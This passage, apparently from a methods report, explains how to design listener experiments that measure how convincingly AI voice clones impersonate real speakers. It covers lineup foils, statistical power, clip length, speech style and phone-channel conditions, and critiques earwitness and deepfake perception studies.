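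Suppose a stricter warning halved the foil rate without changing either d′. The clone's baseline-corrected acceptance would fall only from 0.71 to 0.68, even though the drop in its pick rate from 30% to 19% would look like a big improvement in safety.

### How many listeners the test needs

In the example, the clone got 11 fewer picks than the real voice, a gap of 8.2 percentage points. A standard test of two proportions gives p = 0.16, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the clone's performance runs from 20 points worse than the real voice to 3 points better. For baseline-corrected acceptance, the interval is roughly 0.4 to 1.1, which ranges from a weak imitation to a perfect one.

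An experiment would need about 520 listeners per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size. The foil-only condition needs fewer listeners because each lineup has nine foils and contributes to the average for all nine.

Earwitness experiments are usually much smaller. Pautz and colleagues planned for 45 listeners in each of their six conditions, which gave them an 86% chance of finding moderate evidence for a medium-sized effect, but only a 31% chance for a small one. They argued that small effects would matter less to the police. But they matter a great deal when testing clones, because better models leave a smaller gap to detect.

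A small experiment will usually find no significant difference between a good clone and the real voice, but this doesn't show that listeners can't tell them apart. Showing that two pick rates are nearly equal takes more data than showing that they differ. If the clone were as good as the real voice, an experimenter would need about 1,600 listeners per condition for an 80% chance of showing that the gap is under five percentage points.

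### Why the speakers need sampling too

These figures do not account for differences between lineups, and some people are easier to clone than others. In the data from Tang and Groh, the share of listeners who answered "same" to a clone and its target speaker ranged from 0 to 100% across 400 pairs. Some of this variation was noise, because only about ten people judged each pair. After allowing for that noise, the standard deviation between pairs was still somewhere between 13 and 18 percentage points.

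Listeners also respond differently to different real voices. Schäfer used the same method to draw up two lists of voices for the memory test, but listeners got 60% right with one list and 51% with the other, a difference too large to put down to chance. Barrington and colleagues found that listeners answered "same" more often for men's voices than for women's. *Listeners are biased towards voices of young speakers and female speakers* reports the opposite bias. If an experimenter cloned only a few young women's voices, the result could depend more on how listeners respond to such voices than on how well the model imitates them.

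Adding listeners doesn't solve this. If the gap between clone and real voice varies from speaker to speaker with a standard deviation of τ, the variance of the average gap is

τ²/S + [real(1 − real) + clone(1 − clone)]/n

where S is the number of target speakers and n the number of listeners per condition. More listeners shrink only the second term. The table below uses the pick rates from the worked example and assumes that τ is 15 points, about the middle of the range from Tang and Groh's pairs.

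| Target speakers | Listeners per condition | 95% margin of error for the gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 134 | ±16 points |
| 6 | 520 | ±13 points |
| 6 | Unlimited | ±12 points |
| 50 | 520 | ±7 points |
| 100 | 700 | ±6 points |

With six speakers, adding listeners could never establish an eight-point gap for speakers in general. With 100 speakers, about 700 listeners per condition would restore the 80% chance of detecting it. The value of τ is a guess because nobody has measured it for lineups, but half that value would still leave a margin of six points with six speakers and unlimited listeners.

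Each target speaker needs a matching set of foils, so building lineups for 100 speakers would be a lot of work. This is another reason to use pairs for broad comparisons between models and to keep lineups for a smaller set of speakers chosen to differ in age, gender and accent.

The usual way to analyze such data is a mixed-effects model, a regression that treats the speakers and listeners in the experiment as samples from larger populations. For a test of clones, it might look like this:

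log-odds of a pick = a + b × clone + speaker + (speaker's own clone effect × clone) + listener

"Clone" is 1 for a cloned voice and 0 for a real one, so b is the average effect of cloning. The first speaker term allows some people to be more recognizable than others, and the second allows some to be easier to clone. Without the second term, the model would treat 500 answers about six people as 500 independent pieces of evidence about cloning, and its margin of error would be far too small.

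The listener term matters when people answer more than once. Barrington and colleagues found that 27% of their listeners answered "same" to every pair of a clone and its target speaker, while a quarter did so for 69% of pairs or fewer. In Tang and Groh's experiment, the ten most active listeners gave 30% of all judgements, so a simple average depends heavily on those ten people. In a lineup experiment with one answer per person, everyone counts equally, and the statistical model can't separate a listener's habits from chance. Pautz and colleagues therefore left out the listener term, but they treated their six target speakers as a sample.

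Sometimes the question is about one person, as when a campaign wants to know how well a model can imitate its candidate. Variation between speakers is then irrelevant, and the estimate of 520 listeners per condition applies again. The experimenter should still use several recordings of the candidate and several clones, because one unrepresentative clip could otherwise decide the result.

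## Choosing the other voices in the lineup

The foils largely determine how hard a lineup is. If a clone of a gruff Yorkshireman appears among eight soft-spoken southerners, nearly everyone who remembers the Yorkshireman will pick it, even if the copy is poor. Listeners will miss even his real voice if all eight foils sound almost exactly like him.

Experiments with pairs of clips show how large this effect can be. In *ASR-Based Development of Challenging Speaker Discrimination Tests*, Fröhlich, Dellwo and colleagues asked Swiss police cadets whether two 1.2-second clips came from the same speaker. The cadets got 80.0% right on randomly paired clips, while a separate group got 68.8% right on pairs chosen to be hard. Similar-sounding strangers explain only part of the drop, because the hard set also included pairs in which the same speaker sounded different in each clip. In *Voice Twins*,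 Gerlach, McDougall and colleagues (2023) searched speech databases for unrelated people who sound extremely alike. Their 50 listeners did little better than guessing on 18 of these pairs, but got 80% right on ordinary comparisons.

Baseline-corrected acceptance still depends on the choice of foils. Suppose the foils are so distant that 90% of listeners pick the real voice, 85% pick the clone and 1% pick an average foil. The clone scores 0.94, but any voice of roughly the right type might score as high. With voice twins as foils, perhaps 12% would pick the real voice and 10% an average foil, a gap too small to give a reliable score.

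### How forensic phoneticians choose foils

Under the Home Office advice, the phonetician chooses the other voices from 20 or more interviews, which must all be with people of similar age and "ethnic, regional and social background" to the suspect. This removes the most obvious differences, such as accent, but people with the same accent can still sound very different from each other. McDougall gives the example of a large vocal tract, which makes a voice deeper regardless of where the speaker grew up.

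The phonetician then screens the candidates for accent, inflection, pitch, tone and speed, and keeps eight. Since witnesses aren't phoneticians, McDougall adds a perceptual distance test, which the official advice doesn't mention. Ordinary listeners hear all 36 pairs of different speakers from the nine voices and rate each pair from 1 (very similar) to 9 (very different).

A statistical method called multidimensional scaling turns these ratings into a map on which similar-sounding voices lie close together. Each voice is a point, and the computer moves the points until the distances between them fit the ratings as well as possible. The phonetician reconsiders the foils if one voice lies far from all the others, or if the suspect is badly placed among them.

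Pautz and colleagues used such maps to choose the foils for their nine-voice experiment. The voices came from six groups of 15 young men, each group sharing a single accent. For each group, 20 listeners rated three-second clips of every pairing. The eight voices nearest to the target speaker became his foils, and the ninth-nearest replaced him in the target-absent lineup.

Even with five dimensions, these maps accounted for only 15% to 28% of the variation in the ratings. Some of the rest is presumably disagreement between listeners, since one may give a 4 where another gives a 6.

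The method also did not make all the lineups equally hard. With 15-second samples, six of eight listeners picked one target speaker correctly, but only two of seven picked another. McDougall suggests that some voices are much harder to remember. Some targets may also have had closer foils than others, because a man with an unusual voice may have no similar voices among 14 candidates. The samples are too small to tell. An experimenter can check whether the foils are equally close by comparing the average rated distance between target and foils across lineups, and can search a larger database for foils when the target's voice is distinctive.

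The last step is the mock witness test, which uses people who have never heard the suspect. They read a short summary of the case, listen to the lineup and rate how likely it is that each speaker was being interviewed about that crime. If the suspect gets an extreme average rating, something in his sample, such as a nervous tone or a stray phrase, may mark him as the suspect.

In a test of voice cloning, where there is no crime to describe, the experimenter can describe the target speaker to mock witnesses, for example as "a man in his twenties from York", and ask which voice fits best. If the lineup is fair, their picks should be spread roughly evenly. This method will expose a foil with the wrong accent but probably not one with the wrong timbre. As Pautz and colleagues point out, people have far fewer words for voices than for faces, so a description can't convey much detail. The perceptual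 distance test is the better check on timbre.

### What makes two voices sound alike

Collecting ratings is slow, and choosing foils from acoustic measurements would be much easier. McDougall tested whether this could work by comparing the maps for the six groups with the speakers' average pitch, speaking rate and first four formants. Formants are resonances of the vocal tract that depend on its size and shape.

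| Feature | Groups in which it was linked to perceived similarity |
| --- | --- |
| Pitch | 5 of 6 |
| First formant | 5 of 6 |
| Second formant | 4 of 6 |
| Third formant | 1 of 6 |
| Fourth formant | 1 of 6 |
| Speaking rate | 2 of 6 |

Some of these links are probably due to chance. Each feature could correlate with any of the five dimensions of a group's map, so about eight of the 36 combinations in the table would show a link even if none of the features mattered, and 18 did. Pitch and the first formant show links too often to dismiss, but the results for the third and fourth formants and speaking rate could easily be noise.

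The pattern was inconsistent even within one accent. Three of the groups spoke Standard Southern British English, and only the first formant was linked to similarity in all three. The statistical method also matters. An earlier analysis of the ratings for one of these groups found that pitch was the most important feature, but McDougall's analysis, which used a different version of multidimensional scaling, found no reliable link between pitch and similarity in that group.

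Timbre is harder to measure. In an earlier experiment with 15 speakers, McDougall described voices using a scheme of 33 qualities, such as breathy, creaky and nasal. Average pitch and several qualities produced in the larynx and throat were linked to the most important dimension of the map. Speaking rate again had no clear effect, though three-second clips may be too short for listeners to notice it.

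Measurements can rule out a foil whose pitch is far from the target's. They can't yet identify good foils, because two men with the same pitch and first formant may still sound nothing alike.

### Effective lineup size

A lineup of nine voices may contain only four or five that a listener would seriously consider. Psychologists call the number of plausible voices the effective size and estimate it from how mock witnesses spread their picks. The formula, due to Colin Tredoux and implemented in r4lineups' *esize_T* (2019), a software function for lineup research, is

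effective size = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + p₉²)

where each p is the share of mock witnesses who picked that voice. Suppose that 90 mock witnesses each pick one voice from a lineup of nine:

| How the 90 picks are spread | Effective size |
| --- | --- |
| 10 for each voice | 9 |
| 20 for each of four voices, 2 for each of the other five | 5 |
| 50 for one voice, 5 for each of the other eight | 3 |

In the second lineup, the sum of the squared shares is 4 × (20/90)² + 5 × (2/90)² = 0.2, so the effective size is 5. In the third, one voice stands out, but the effective size would be 3 whether that voice was the clone or a foil. The experimenter should therefore also report how many mock witnesses picked the clone, which in a fair lineup would be about one in nine.

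Both figures require a reasonable number of mock witnesses. *Statistical Considerations when Determining Measures of Lineup Size and Lineup Bias* (Tredoux, 1999) gives an example in which 8 of 21 mock witnesses pick the suspect from a lineup of six. That is 38%, more than double the 17% expected by chance, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 17% to 59%. Small samples also make the effective size look too low, because random picks are rarely perfectly even. A completely fair lineup of nine voices would average an effective size of about 6.5 with 20 mock witnesses and 8.3 with 100.

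Adding foils increases a lineup's effective size by less than the number of foils added. The *Eyewitness Lineup Identity (ELI) database*, a collection of crime videos and photographs for research on face lineups, reports average effective sizes of 4.0, 5.3 and 6.6 for lineups of 6, 9 and 12 people, calculated from the picks in lineups without the culprit. An experimenter testing a clone can calculate effective size the same way from the picks in the foil-only lineup, to estimate how many of the voices are plausible to people who have heard the target speaker.

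Implausible foils inflate a clone's score. The invented clone in the previous section scored 0.71 with a foil baseline of 9.5%, averaged over nine voices. If only five of those voices were plausible, they would get about 17% each, and using that as the baseline would lower the clone's score to 0.61. *Estimation of eyewitness error rates in fair and biased lineups* (2023) makes the same point about innocent suspects in face lineups: dividing the wrong picks by the lineup's effective size, instead of the total number of people in it, accounts for the implausible ones.

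### Choosing foils with software

Large studies of voice cloning have too many speakers for a phonetician to match by hand. Barrington and colleagues used TitaNet, an automatic speaker verification (ASV) model, to match each of their 220 speakers with the one whose speaker embedding was most similar. Tang and Groh instead sorted 100 public figures into sets of five by dialect group, gender and age, and compared each person only with the other four in the set.

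Demographic matching is easy to explain and doesn't depend on any software, but the matched voices still vary a lot in how alike they sound. Across Tang and Groh's 400 pairs of real recordings from different speakers, the share of listeners who answered "same" had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. About 39 people judged each pair, so most of this variation reflects real differences between pairs. Speakers in a group shared only a dialect, a gender and an age bracket, and some sounded much more alike than others.

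Embeddings can search thousands of speakers for a close match, but a close match for the software isn't necessarily one for a listener. Within Tang and Groh's groups, the correlation between TitaNet's similarity scores and listeners' judgements was only 0.38, and the best of the 11 models they tested reached 0.54. With a correlation of 0.38, a foil that TitaNet scores as two standard deviations closer to the target than average would be only about 0.8 standard deviations closer to a listener's ear. (This is a rough figure, and the correlation would probably be higher among more varied speakers.)

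Pitch is one reason for the gap. It affects how similar two voices sound, but the input to the ASV model that Fröhlich and colleagues used leaves it out. They therefore measured pitch separately and paired different speakers only if their average pitches were within 10 Hz of each other for women or 15 Hz for men.

Software is still useful for making a shortlist. *Exploring the relationship between voice similarity estimates by listeners* found that similarity ratings from 106 listeners correlated positively with scores from a system that uses phonetic features. Gerlach and colleagues also used software to find their voice twins, and listeners then confirmed that the twins were hard to tell apart. An experimenter could use software to reduce a large database to 30 candidates, then have listeners rate each against the target. That takes 30 comparisons, plus 36 more to check the final nine voices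 against one another.

However, the foils should not be chosen with the same software that will score the clone. If TitaNet selects the foils, they will be the voices it is most likely to confuse with the target. It will then accept more foils than with any other selection, and a good clone may score only slightly above them. Listeners don't have this handicap, because they may notice differences that the software misses, so an experiment comparing them with TitaNet would be biased in their favor.

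Scoring the clone with a second ASV model helps only partly. Tang and Groh found correlations of 0.73 to 0.96 between the scores of the six ASV models they tested, so a second model may well confuse the same voices. Listeners' ratings are a more independent way to choose the foils.

### When the clone is the only synthetic voice

Even well-matched foils may differ from the clone in sound quality, for example in the breaths and background noise that gave away the real recordings in Baroudi and colleagues' experiment. If a lineup contains eight real recordings and one clone, some listeners may reject the clone because it sounds unnatural, and others may pick it because it stands out. Either way, the pick rate no longer measures only whether the clone sounds like the target speaker.

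The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. In Barrington and colleagues' identity task, the median rate of "same" answers for two different people was 11% when both recordings were real and 3.6% when one was a clone. Listeners may have heard the difference in sound quality as a difference in speaker. But the paper describes matching for similarity only for the real pairs, so the pairs with a clone may have contained less similar people. Tang and Groh drew both kinds of pair from the same groups and found almost no difference.

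The first precaution is to process every clip the same way. Barrington and colleagues converted their clones to the same file format, sample rate and loudness as the real recordings. Otherwise, listeners could pick out a clone because it was louder or had less hiss. Processing can't add breaths or hesitations that the model failed to produce, and it shouldn't, because their absence is a fault of the clone.

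To see whether the clone still stands out, the experimenter can borrow a check from Dutch face lineups. *The confidence-accuracy relationship for lineup decisions holds for the Dutch identification procedure* describes having observers point out any candidate who stands out for any reason, dropping or replacing those candidates, and repeating the check. For voices, people who have never heard the target speaker could listen to the lineup and say whether any recording sounds different from the rest. If far more than one in nine of those who name a recording choose the clone, the lineup has a problem that better-matched voices won't fix.

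Additional lineups can then measure how much sound quality affects the picks:

| Voice being tested | Other eight voices | What the pick rate shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clone of the target speaker | Real foils | Whether the clone passes among real voices |
| Clone of a ninth foil | Real foils | Whether listeners pick a voice because it sounds synthetic |
| Clone of the target speaker | Cloned foils | Whether the clone is recognizable when every voice is synthetic |

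The second lineup is the simplest control. The experimenter compares the cloned foil's pick rate with that of the same person's real recording in the foil-only lineup. If listeners pick the clone more often, they are probably responding to its sound quality. Detecting a rise from 9.5% to 15% would take about 560 listeners in each condition. The control is worse at detecting whether listeners avoid synthetic voices, because they rarely pick any given foil and the rate has little room to fall.

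In the third lineup, the same model clones all nine voices, so sound quality is much less of a clue. If listeners pick the target's clone much more often here than among real foils, they were probably rejecting it there because it sounded synthetic, not because it sounded like someone else.

Cloned foils, however, can make a bad model look good, because listeners can't rule out its clone for sounding robotic when all nine voices do. Someone who gets a scam call doesn't hear eight other synthetic voices for comparison, so the lineup with real foils is a better guide to whether a clone would fool people in practice.

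Cloning can also undo the matching. If a model pulls voices towards the average, as Sun and colleagues describe, foils that were equally distant from the target may end up closer together or further from it, so listeners have to rate them again after cloning. Software may not be an adequate substitute for these listeners. *Automatic assessment of voice similarity and its implications for forensic applications* (2024), a Cambridge doctoral thesis, concludes that assessing how similar synthetic speech is to a target speaker may require a different approach from assessing natural speech.

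Cloned foils also make scoring harder. Baseline-corrected acceptance needs a pick rate for the target's real voice, but the real recording would stand out among eight cloned foils. It is safer to compare the clone only with the cloned foils, using d′ and the raw pick rates. This requires another lineup, with nine cloned foils, as the baseline.

The cloned ninth foil, the clone among cloned foils and the new baseline add three conditions to the original three, which roughly doubles the number of listeners needed. Every model also needs its own set of cloned foils, so testing five models on 20 target speakers with nine foils each would take 900 foil clones. The foils' speakers also have to agree to be cloned, since agreeing to be recorded for a database doesn't necessarily cover cloning. Researchers could reduce the number of listeners and clones by running these extra lineups for a few target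 speakers and using real foils for the rest.

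## Clip length, spoken content and recording conditions

Two experimenters could test the same model on the same target speakers and get different results because one played five-second clips of people reading aloud and the other played a minute of conversation. A different microphone or room could also change the results.

### Three durations

In a test of voice cloning, "clip length" can refer to the length of three different recordings: the cloning audio that the model copies, the exposure audio from which listeners learn the real voice, and the test clip that they judge. A claim like "ten seconds is enough" could be about any of them.

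| | Cloning audio | Exposure audio | Test clip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pautz and colleagues | None (no clones) | 60 s | 15, 30 or 60 s |
| Tang and Groh | About 12 s | About 12 s | About 12 s |
| Barrington and colleagues | Two of the speaker's 32 responses | About 5 s | About 5 s |

The lengths for the two cloning studies are averages. Both used same-or-different tests, in which the exposure audio is the first clip of each pair.

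The length of the cloning audio varies widely. The Qwen model described earlier needs three seconds. Adank and Wang (2026) say in *Voice clones are easier to understand in noise than their human originals* that current systems can produce a high-quality voice from ten seconds. *Can Artificial Intelligence Accurately Clone Dysphonic Voices?*, from the Acoustical Society of America, used about a minute per speaker. According to the technology site Notebookcheck, a 2026 study by the Barcelona Supercomputing Center found that F5-TTS lost about 31% of its speaker similarity when the cloning audio was shortened from 7.7 seconds to 5.5. A result for one length may therefore not hold for another, even with the same model.

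Longer exposure helps listeners recognize the real voice. Thiessen (2018), in *Factors That Influence Earwitness Confidence*, reviews an experiment by Yarmey and Matthys in which people heard a speaker for 18 seconds to six minutes. Those who heard at least two minutes picked the speaker from target-present lineups about 20 percentage points more often than those who heard 36 seconds or less. Longer exposure could make a clone either more convincing or less, because listeners who remember the real voice better may notice more of the resemblance but also more of the faults.

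### The dip at 30 seconds

Pautz and colleagues kept the exposure audio at 60 seconds and varied only the test clips.

| Length of each test clip | Nine voices: picked the target | d′ | Six voices: picked the target | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 s | 20 of 44 (45%) | 1.15 | 16 of 45 (36%) | 1.42 |
| 30 s | 14 of 44 (32%) | 0.79 | 14 of 43 (33%) | 0.71 |
| 60 s | 17 of 46 (37%) | 1.28 | 21 of 46 (46%) | 1.34 |

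Pautz and colleagues had expected short clips to work best, because hearing other voices easily disrupts the memory of a voice. A lineup of nine 60-second clips lasts nine minutes, while one with 15-second clips takes just over two. But longer clips give listeners a fuller impression of each voice. They suggest that listeners benefit from low interference at 15 seconds and from the extra information at 60, while 30-second clips add interference without enough extra information to make up for it.

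That could be true, but a difference of six listeners (20 hits versus 14) is weak evidence for it. A standard test of the two proportions gives p = 0.19, and Pautz and colleagues found no reliable difference between any two lengths in either experiment.

They also describe listeners in the 30-second condition as no better than chance, because the evidence that d′ was above zero fell short of their threshold. But in the nine-voice lineups, the 95% interval for that d′ is 0.12 to 1.61, which excludes zero. It also overlaps heavily with the interval for 15 seconds (0.40 to 2.00). The 15-second condition passed the threshold and the 30-second condition narrowly missed it, but this doesn't show that performance differed between them.

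The published d′ values are especially sensitive to a few listeners' answers because they exclude everyone who picked a foil from a target-present lineup. With nine voices, that leaves only 18 to 23 listeners at each clip length, of whom three, four and two answered "none". If two of the four at 30 seconds had picked the target speaker instead, 89% of the remaining listeners would have been right, the same as at 60 seconds. The formula from the worked example, which counts all listeners, gives a d′ of 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0 for nine voices and 0.8, 0.6 and 1.0 for six. The dip at 30 seconds remains, but it is very small in the six-voice lineups.

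The six-voice experiment is not an independent replication, because it used the same six target speakers and the same kind of spliced samples. If the 30-second samples happened to contain less distinctive speech, both experiments would show a dip. Smith and colleagues found no such dip in *Voice parade procedures*, where listeners picked the target speaker in 9 of 23 lineups with 15-second clips and 8 of 21 with 30-second clips. Small earwitness experiments often produce odd patterns like the dip. In Yarmey and Matthys's experiment, 34% of listeners were right after hearing the speaker once, 50% after hearing the speaker twice and 35% after three times.

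Across Pautz and colleagues' two experiments, the hit rate was 40% at 15 seconds and 41% at 60 seconds, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points on the difference. This supports the proposal to cut police samples to 15 seconds. Length may still matter for clones, because a listener might need 40 seconds to notice, for instance, that every sentence has the same intonation.

### Length and scripted speech in pairs

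Barrington and colleagues' clips were much shorter on average but ranged from 0.9 to 53 seconds. The researchers used regressions to estimate how length and scripted speech affected the two tasks:

| | Longer clips | Scripted speech |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Same person" answers | More | More |
| Correct real-or-fake answers | More | Fewer |

Clip length had modest effects. If the researchers scaled length in the usual way, lengthening a pair of clips from the 25th to the 75th percentile would raise the rate of "same" answers from, say, 83% to 89%. The same change in a single clip would raise real-or-fake accuracy from 61% to about 65%.

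We can't conclude from these results that longer clones are better at passing for the person and worse at passing for human. The identity regression included only pairs with one speaker, either two real clips or a real clip and a clone, so it can't show whether longer clips also made listeners more willing to accept two different people as the same. It also estimated a single length effect for real and cloned pairs together, so we don't know whether length helped clones as much as real voices.

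Clip length was also correlated with whether the speech was scripted. The scripted clips were single sentences, while the unscripted ones came from open-ended questions that speakers were supposed to answer for about 30 seconds. Most long clips were therefore spontaneous and most short ones were read aloud, so the regression relied on clips that broke this pattern to separate the two effects. In the identity task, it linked both longer clips and scripted speech to more "same" answers, although scripted clips were usually shorter. Opposing effects like these can be real, but they are also common when the data can't separate two variables well.

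Even the direction of the scriptedness effect is somewhat uncertain, because the coefficients in both published tables have the opposite sign from the description in the text. For the real-or-fake task, the text is probably right, since it agrees with the raw scores from a follow-up experiment, but the identity task has no such check.

The follow-up used 25 new clips, including longer scripted and shorter unscripted ones, and 30 new listeners. Median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips, 77% for unscripted ones and 83% for clips that combined the two, such as a speaker reading out a question and then answering it. Length and scriptedness were still correlated, and neither had a statistically significant effect when the researchers put both into one regression.

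The follow-up also had too few clips to establish whether length affects accuracy. Barrington and colleagues report a correlation of 0.245 between a clip's length and how often listeners judged it correctly, with p < 0.001. If they calculated this from the 25 new clips alone, p should be about 0.24. Adding listeners wouldn't make up for the small number of clips. The follow-up covered only the real-or-fake task, so it doesn't show whether clip length affects identity judgements.

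An experimenter can avoid the problem by recording each speaker both reading and talking freely, then cutting clips of the same lengths from both recordings.

### What read sentences hide

People reading aloud don't have to decide what to say next, so they hesitate less and keep a steadier pace than in conversation. They also rarely laugh or interrupt themselves. A clone's speech is always generated from a text, so comparing it with a recording of a person reading hides many of the ways the two might differ.

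Using the words of a real conversation only partly solves this. Barrington and colleagues made their unscripted clones from transcripts by Whisper, a speech recognition model that tends to leave out hesitations, so the clones may have spoken a tidier version of what the person said. Six clips in the main real-or-fake task were classified correctly by all listeners. All six were real, five were unscripted, and they contained "um"s, mouth clicks and background noise.

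Spontaneous speech also makes real people harder to recognize. *Implicit voice learning through discrimination outperforms explicit listen-and-memorize tasks* cites earlier experiments in which listeners remembered voices less well from read sentences than from single vowels, and performed close to chance with spontaneous speech. Tests that use conversational speech may therefore need longer exposure audio.

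Emotion can matter more than length. Thiessen describes an experiment by Saslove and Yarmey in which listeners heard a woman speaking in a hostile tone. On a scale that combined accuracy with confidence, they scored 5.15 out of 6 when the lineup voices were also hostile and 2.37 when they weren't. In another experiment, people who had heard a whispered monologue did much worse on a lineup of normal voices than people who had heard the monologue in normal speech.

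If listeners learn a calm voice and then hear an upset clone, many may reject it because of the emotion. The lineup with the real voice therefore needs a recording of that person sounding upset, and the foils need to sound upset too. Actors could record all of these without being distressed.

*Synthetic Speech, Real Signal* (2026) found that open-source voice-cloning models kept most of the information that software uses to recognize traits such as mood, though listeners might not hear the same emotions in the clones. In *Acoustic and perceptual differences between standard and accented speech* (2026), listeners rated clones of accented speakers as less similar to the originals but easier to understand. Cloning may have removed some of the accent that made those speakers recognizable, so a test that uses only standard accents could overstate how well a model impersonates people.

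The topic of a conversation can also affect which voice people pick. In Thiessen's own experiments, listeners heard a criminal, neutral or vulnerable conversation and then rated how confident they were that each of six voices was the speaker's. When the speaker's voice was not among the six, listeners gave high-pitched voices the lowest ratings after the criminal conversation and low-pitched voices the lowest ratings after the vulnerable one. The clips in a lineup should therefore use different words but cover similar subjects.

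### Rooms, phone lines and noise

Changing the recording can affect listeners' judgments more than replacing a real voice with a clone. When Tang and Groh took both clips from a single recording, listeners answered "same" 91% of the time, compared with 69% for two recordings of one person and 59% for a recording and a clone. Using a different recording therefore lowered the rate by 22 points, and using a clone lowered it by another 10. Part of the 22-point drop comes from day-to-day changes in a person's voice, and part comes from the microphone and room.

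HeyGen Research's *HeyGen Voice* (2026), a company paper on a commercial cloning system, shows the same effect within one model. The model has two settings. One copies the recording's acoustics and delivery, and the other adapts both to a picture of the speaker, which in this test showed a podcast studio. Listeners compared the two versions with a ten-second excerpt of the real voice, usually recorded on an everyday device in an untreated room. Of the listeners who had a preference, 72% said the version that kept the original sound was more similar to the real voice.

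The company has an interest in making its product look good, but less reason to favor one of its own settings over another. The room and the delivery changed at the same time, so the comparison can't separate their effects. It does show that a clone can score lower on a similarity test because it sounds too clean.

This is another reason to make the clone from the real test recording, and to choose foils recorded in similar rooms with similar microphones.

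Matching a phone call takes more work. According to *Acoustic compression in Zoom audio does not compromise voice recognition performance*, landlines carry frequencies of roughly 300 to 3,400 Hz, and modern mobile and internet calls roughly 50 to 7,000 Hz. Phone lines also distort the frequencies they carry, and mobile connections can change during a call. In that paper, Zoom's compression did not harm recognition of real voices, and Thiessen cites an earlier experiment in which the telephone made no significant difference either.

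A narrow-band line may affect clones differently. It could help a clone by hiding a faint metallic sound at high frequencies, or hurt it by removing details that the model had copied well. There is little research on this. Klein, Tak and colleagues (2026) say in *The Effect of Telephony Transmission on Source Tracing of Audio Deepfakes* that work on identifying which system made a deepfake has also mostly ignored narrow-band speech. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) studies scam calls that combine a cloned familiar voice with a trusted caller ID, so it addresses the whole deception more than the voice alone.

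To simulate a phone call, the experimenter should pass every test clip, including the real voice and the foils, through the same line or simulated codec. The exposure audio can stay at full quality if the test represents a listener who knows the speaker in person. Even without a phone condition, all clips need the same frequency range. Tang and Groh generated their clones as audio sampled at 16 kHz, which contains nothing above 8,000 Hz, so any real recording with a wider range would need the same limit.

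The same noise doesn't affect every clip equally. Adank and Wang played sentences from ten speakers and their clones to 80 people at four noise levels, and the clones were up to 13.4% more intelligible than the real voices. The advantage also held for older listeners and for Americans hearing British accents, according to PsyPost's *AI voice clones are easier to understand in noisy environments*. A noisy lineup could therefore favor the clone because listeners can hear more of it, or hurt it because the real speaker would have been harder to understand. Running the same lineups without noise would show how much the noise changes the results.

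The experimenter should equalize loudness before adding noise, so that the ratio of speech to noise is the same in every clip. Barrington and colleagues matched the clips' peak amplitude, but if a clip contains one loud laugh, this can make its speech quieter than the speech in other clips. Matching the average level of the speech is safer. In a laboratory, the experimenter can also measure the playback volume, as Smith and colleagues did with an artificial ear.

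### Which conditions to test

No single length or style represents every impersonation, so a test should cover several:

| | Main setting | Also test | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloning audio | 10 s | 3 s and 60 s | Covers the range from short voice samples to longer recordings |
| Exposure audio | 60 s | 6 min | Matches the lineup experiments, then gives listeners a stronger memory |
| Test clip | 15 s | 5 s and 40 s | 5 s is typical of paired tests, and the Biden robocall lasted 40 s |
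| Speech style | Calm conversation | Reading aloud and upset conversation | Separates the voice from delivery and emotion |
| Channel | Full bandwidth | Narrow-band phone | Covers clear recordings and landline calls |

Testing every combination would take 108 conditions and, at 520 listeners each, more than 56,000 people for the clone lineups alone. A study needs only to combine all three test lengths with all three speech styles, which avoids the problem in Barrington and colleagues' data, and then change the other settings one at a time, for a total of 13 conditions. Most of these can use same-or-different pairs, with lineups only for the main setting and the six-minute exposure.

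Clip lengths should count only speech, not long silences. Pautz and colleagues put a second of silence between excerpts, so their 60-second samples contained less than 60 seconds of talking. A minimum length is also useful. One of Tang and Groh's 9,900 recordings lasts only 0.09 seconds, too short for one of the speaker models to score.

The results should appear as a curve for each speech style, with the acceptance rates of the real voice, the clone and the foils at every length. Suppose a test with same-or-different pairs gave these invented results:

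| Test clip | Real voice | Clone | Foil | Baseline-corrected acceptance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 s | 80% | 72% | 30% | 0.84 |
| 15 s | 88% | 74% | 20% | 0.79 |
| 40 s | 92% | 69% | 12% | 0.71 |

As clips get longer, the clone's acceptance rate barely changes, but its score falls because listeners get better at recognizing the real voice and rejecting the foils. The average score of 0.78 would therefore be too high for a message as long as the Biden robocall.

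## Listeners who know the speaker

Most listeners in the experiments described so far had heard the target speaker for a minute or less. Someone who gets a call from an AI imitating her brother has heard his real voice for decades, in many moods and over bad phone lines, so she should be harder to fool than a stranger. But she also expects him to call sometimes and cares about him, so she may believe a voice that a stranger would question.

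### Recognizing a voice and matching two voices

Listeners who know the speaker don't need a second recording, because they can compare the clip with a memory of the voice built up over many occasions. Without that memory, a listener has to compare two recordings and judge whether they differ too much to come from one person, without knowing how much that person's voice varies.

The psychologist Nadine Lavan distinguishes between telling different people apart and "telling people together", which means recognizing that varied recordings come from the same person. Listeners who don't know the speaker are especially bad at telling people together. *The Curious Case of Impersonators and Singers* describes an experiment in which listeners sorted clips of two people from a TV show. Those who had never watched the show typically thought they were hearing six or seven people, and the highest count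 was 17. Those who knew the show typically gave the right answer of two, though their highest count was 12.

People change their pitch, speed and style depending on where they are and who they are talking to, and a stranger can't easily tell a change of mood from a change of speaker. So when strangers say that a clone and a real recording come from different people, they may be reacting to a difference that the speaker's friends would consider normal.

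Knowing the speaker helps with both tasks. In *Sorting Through the Impact of Familiarity when Processing Vocal Identity*, people who knew three speakers personally were better than people who didn't at grouping clips of one voice and at separating similar clips of different voices. However, *Familiarity and task context shape the use of acoustic information* (2021) concludes that listeners use whatever information the situation offers, whether or not they know the voice.

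### How well people know a partner's voice

*Highly accurate and robust identity perception from personally familiar voices* (Kanber, Lavan and McGettigan, 2022) recorded 16 couples who had been together for more than five years on average and talked for about 35 hours a week. A week or two later, 31 of these 32 people took an online test. They first learned a stranger's voice from 24 short clips and a quiz with feedback, in which they recognized it 81% of the time. They then heard clips of their partner, the stranger and a speaker who was new to them, and said which of the three was speaking.

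One task used only hesitation sounds such as "um", which lasted about 0.6 seconds. Another used whole sentences, most of which the researchers had altered to make the speaker sound more masculine or feminine. The smaller alteration shifted pitch by two semitones and apparent vocal-tract length by one, and the larger alteration doubled both shifts. Guessing would be correct 33% of the time.

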